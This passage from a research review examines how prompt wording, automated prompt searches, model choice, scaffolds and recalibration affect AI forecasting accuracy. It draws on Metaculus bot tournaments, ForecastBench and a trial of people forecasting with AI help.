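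Several prompts were also poor versions of the methods they were meant to test. Self-consistency normally means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. In the study's version, the model wrote all its answers in one reply, so the earlier answers were in its context when it wrote the later ones. A single model also wrote both sides of the simulated debates. The results are therefore weak evidence about methods that use separate calls to a model.

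The premortem prompt had the wrong time frame. The model had to imagine that "It's one year from now" and explain why the event had or had not happened, although every question resolved within weeks. For a question about launches before the end of 2024, a model could therefore consider events that came too late to count. The same wording appears in three of the second experiment's combinations, including All Human, which still had the best score.

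The control prompt also left the models free to reason before answering. Wording may matter more when it determines whether the models can reason at all. Karger and colleagues limited replies to their plain prompt to 50 tokens, enough for little more than a number, but allowed 1,300 for the scratchpad prompt. On their full set of 1,000 questions, without news or crowd forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the scratchpad, scoring 0.144 against 0.163 with the plain prompt. The older Claude 3 Opus did worse with it, scoring 0.171 against 0.161. Half of those questions asked about combinations of two events, which require more calculation than the questions in the 2025 study.

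Finally, all the models date from 2024, and sensitivity to wording can change from one generation to the next. When Halawi and colleagues tried five versions of a plain prompt on 14 earlier models, average scores ranged from 0.246 to 0.279, a much wider spread than among most prompts in the 2025 study. Newer models are also far better forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, though these systems could use search and other tools.

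Some evidence suggests that newer models also gain little from a change of prompt. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 could predict the results of economics studies. One alternative prompt asked for a structured reference class drawn from the relevant literature, and another for a mixture of scenarios to be considered. Neither improved accuracy consistently across models.

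## Prompt searches, live tournaments and people using AI help

People wrote or chose almost all of the 55 prompts in the 2025 study before seeing how well they worked. A program can instead write prompts, score them and build on the best.

### An automated search for better prompts

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, published a search of this kind in June 2025 as *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*. It used 112 yes-or-no questions that were still open on Metaculus, so no model could have known the answers. The search had four steps:

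1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search tool Perplexity researched the subject online and came up with 25 prompts.
2. The model under test answered each question once with each prompt, and the program scored its forecasts.
3. Gemini wrote 25 new prompts from the five best. It "mutated" some, revising them in light of the reasoning behind their worst forecasts, and "bred" others by combining them.
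4. The program repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had tested 100 prompts.

In this design one model improves the prompts that another will use, whereas Kacholia had models revise their own.

Wilson ran the search separately for three models, then tested the best prompts for each on 230 new questions to check that their earlier good results were not due to luck.

Unlike those in the 2025 study, these models received a summary of recent news with each question. The control prompt was also more elaborate, with instructions to note how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. It also included the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo, so the baseline for the search already contained forecasting advice.

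As the questions had not resolved, Wilson scored each forecast against the Metaculus crowd's, treating the crowd's forecast as the true probability. With p for the model's forecast and c for the crowd's,

Score = 100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. If the crowd's forecast is 80%, a model that also forecasts 80% scores 28, and one that forecasts 95% scores 8. Scoring against the crowd's forecast removes the luck of how each event turns out, but it also penalizes a model for being more accurate than the crowd. If the true chance was 95%, the second model got the lower score despite giving the better forecast.

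The table gives the results on the 230 new questions, with 90% confidence intervals. Copying the crowd exactly would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Control prompt | Top prompt from the search | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

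Only GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest and weakest of the three, improved significantly. Even with its best prompt, it scored lower than GPT-4.1 did with the control prompt. GPT-4.1 gained 6.5 points, but the intervals overlap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best with the control.

GPT-4.1-nano's large gain may not mean that its judgement improved much, because this scoring rule penalises extreme forecasts far more heavily than the Brier score. Answering 99% when the crowd's forecast is 50% scores −233, which lowers the average over 230 questions by one point. A prompt that stopped the model from making 18 such forecasts would account for the whole improvement.

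The best prompts for GPT-4.1, which relied heavily on arguing both sides of the question, also beat the control with GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, two other OpenAI models. They did worse than the control with Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson saw this as a tentative sign that a good prompt for one model also works on others from the same company, but not on other companies' models. He also found that many of the 100 prompts scored below the control, and that these prompts also did poorly on the new questions.

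### The optimized prompt in live play

Metaculus then tested the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt in its fall 2025 tournament for forecasting programs, or "bots". The tournament uses the peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same questions, so zero is average. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of its own analyses and other research, the bot with the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points over about 350 questions, while the bot with the ordinary prompt averaged 4.71.

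Metaculus published these results in May 2026, in the second part of its analysis of automated prompting. Several explanations are possible, but none has been tested. The crowd forecasts used in the search may have been out of date, or the search questions may have differed from those in the tournament. The search also scored each prompt on single forecasts, while Metaculus's bots normally combine five.

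In spring 2026 a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt averaged 6.84 and ranked seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself. Metaculus did not identify the prompt in its spring analysis, so it may not be the one that had disappointing results in the fall. The published top 12 contains no GPT-4.1 bot with the ordinary prompt. If Metaculus ran one, it averaged less than the 12th-place bot's 5.89, at least 0.95 points behind the optimized bot. The optimized bot's 95% interval runs from 3.10 to 10.57, so a lead of that size could easily be luck.

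Other research suggests that adding information to a prompt may help more than changing its style. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked them to forecast through a fictional story. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, studied a different task, in which a model continues a series of numbers using its history and a written description of the circumstances. Adding worked examples of similar tasks to the prompt improved accuracy substantially, even for the largest models. Unlike an instruction to consider base rates, those examples gave the models something to learn from.

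### One prompt, many models

Metaculus's tournaments also test how much the choice of model matters. Since 2024, Metaculus has entered bots that run on different models but share nearly the same prompt, which was the control in Wilson's search. Each bot typically gets a news summary, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them.

In the first quarter of 2025, the bot running OpenAI's o1 came first and the one running the older GPT-4o came 44th, second to last. The GPT-4o bot had placed fourth two tournaments earlier. Most competitors used cheaper models than o1, and Metaculus concluded that "models matter more than prompts".

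In spring 2026 Metaculus also tested the effect of longer reasoning by running eight models at both a standard setting and one that allowed more reasoning. All eight did better with more. The published results include scores for three of these pairs. GPT-5.1 improved the most, from 4.56 to 11.32, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 2.7 points and GPT-5.2 gained 2.2. The last two gains are only slightly larger than the two-point gap between the GPT-4.1 prompts in the fall, so a prompt can matter about as much as a modest change in the model's settings. But more reasoning helped every time, while the optimized prompt lost in the fall and may have won in the spring. The eight comparisons used the same questions, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the questions had differed.

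### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold is the program around a model that searches for news, calls the model several times and combines or adjusts its answers. Scaffolds made less difference when many competitors used weak models. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey used a leading model, and bots with the best scaffolds had begun to pull ahead. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot fell from second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

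In fall 2025, the top five scaffolded bots beat a baseline bot running GPT-5 by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Metaculus estimates that new models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so it equates a good scaffold with about nine months of progress. That is probably too high, since luck will have raised the scores of the top five bots in a large field. But the baseline bot already used news and five forecasts per question, so the gap measures only what a more elaborate scaffold adds.

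Search is the most obvious benefit of scaffolds, and the better ones search repeatedly, using what they find to decide what to look up next. When AIA Forecaster's developers removed its search in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as high.

Combining repeated forecasts improved accuracy in Murphy's system, and 86% of the prize-winning bots also did it in fall 2025. Winners called a model about 28 times per question on average, compared with seven for the others. The winners usually divided these calls among research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results.

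Recalibration corrects a consistent bias after the model has answered. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts the probability p to log odds, multiplies by one number and adds another:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

The developer chooses a and b to fit earlier questions whose answers are known. If a bot's forecasts have been too close to 50%, a will be greater than 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, 70% becomes 78%. If the forecasts have been too high on average, b will be negative.

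On yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016. Base Rate First, one of the better prompts in the 2025 study's first experiment, had the same average gain over the control. For developers with a record of past forecasts, recalibration is more dependable because it measures the model's bias directly and needs no change to the prompt.

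### Base rates and Bayesian prompts in the bot-maker surveys

Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament, 29 of them prize winners. Among the winners, those who said their bots calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (correlation 0.38, p = 0.032). About six of the top 15 (40%) reported doing so, compared with about one in the bottom half (7%).

The pattern did not last into the spring 2026 survey, in which Metaculus found a correlation of 0.02 between base rates and score. The correlation for setting upper and lower limits on forecasts, which had been even stronger in the fall at 0.48, dropped to −0.03. None of the 33 features in the spring survey had a significant link with score after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The two surveys are not exactly comparable, because the fall correlations cover only prize winners and the spring ones also cover non-winners.

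Even a stable correlation would not show that base rates cause better forecasts. A team that calculates them may also use a better model, do more research or check its work more carefully. In fall 2025 the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half. The sample also overrepresents prize winners, because they had to complete the survey and others did not. In the spring, 62% of the respondents analyzed had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participants. Isolating the effect would require running the same bot with and without base rates on the same questions.

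Prompts labelled "Bayesian" did badly in both of Metaculus's prompt searches, as the Bayesian Reasoning prompt had in the 2025 study. The search results are better evidence than a survey correlation, because the prompts ran on the same models and questions as the control. They also suggest that a lack of news was not the only reason the 2025 prompt failed. But there were few such prompts, and Wilson noticed the pattern in the first search only by skimming the results.

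### How AI compares with human forecasters

Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their record on the site. On a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot forecast / Pro forecast), so a negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03. It would get about that score on a question if it gave an event a 57% chance, the Pros gave it 70%, and the event happened.

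Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the gap had shrunk to −1.25 by spring 2026. The latest figure, published on 1 December 2026, is −0.26, and the Pros' lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found no clear change since the spring.

Either team could be moderately better despite the small gap, because the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points on either side of it. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring.

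Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters and found no significant difference for the top system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), or for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). On market questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry had ranked above the median superforecaster forecast. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on the current questions. It planned a new round for fall 2026.

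Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the market questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records and are unlike the problems the company's clients bring. Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices the model was shown. This objection applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, because bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

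Neither comparison tests prompting on its own. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. Each stage may use a carefully written prompt, but the results do not show how much the wording contributes.

### When people ask an AI for help

Metaculus points out that the human standard is moving because human forecasters can use AI too. It cites a trial in which 991 people made forecasts with an AI assistant, published by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues in 2024 as *AI-Augmented Predictions*. The trial also tested prompting, because the researchers gave two groups assistants based on the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, but instructed one assistant to forecast like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates.

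The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Participants answered six questions and could consult their assistant as much as they liked.

In the preregistered analysis, both GPT-4 Turbo assistants made people significantly more accurate than the control group, by 24% to 28%. An assistant told to forecast badly was therefore about as useful as one told to forecast well. Its users could still get information from the model, ask follow-up questions and ignore advice that seemed too confident. The control group had neither the stronger model nor any numerical forecasts, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two mattered more.

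The researchers then found that one of the six questions had produced extreme results. Without it, the superforecaster assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. A difference of 12 percentage points would make it worth choosing the prompt carefully, at least to avoid a bad one. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and there were so few questions that dropping one changed the result.
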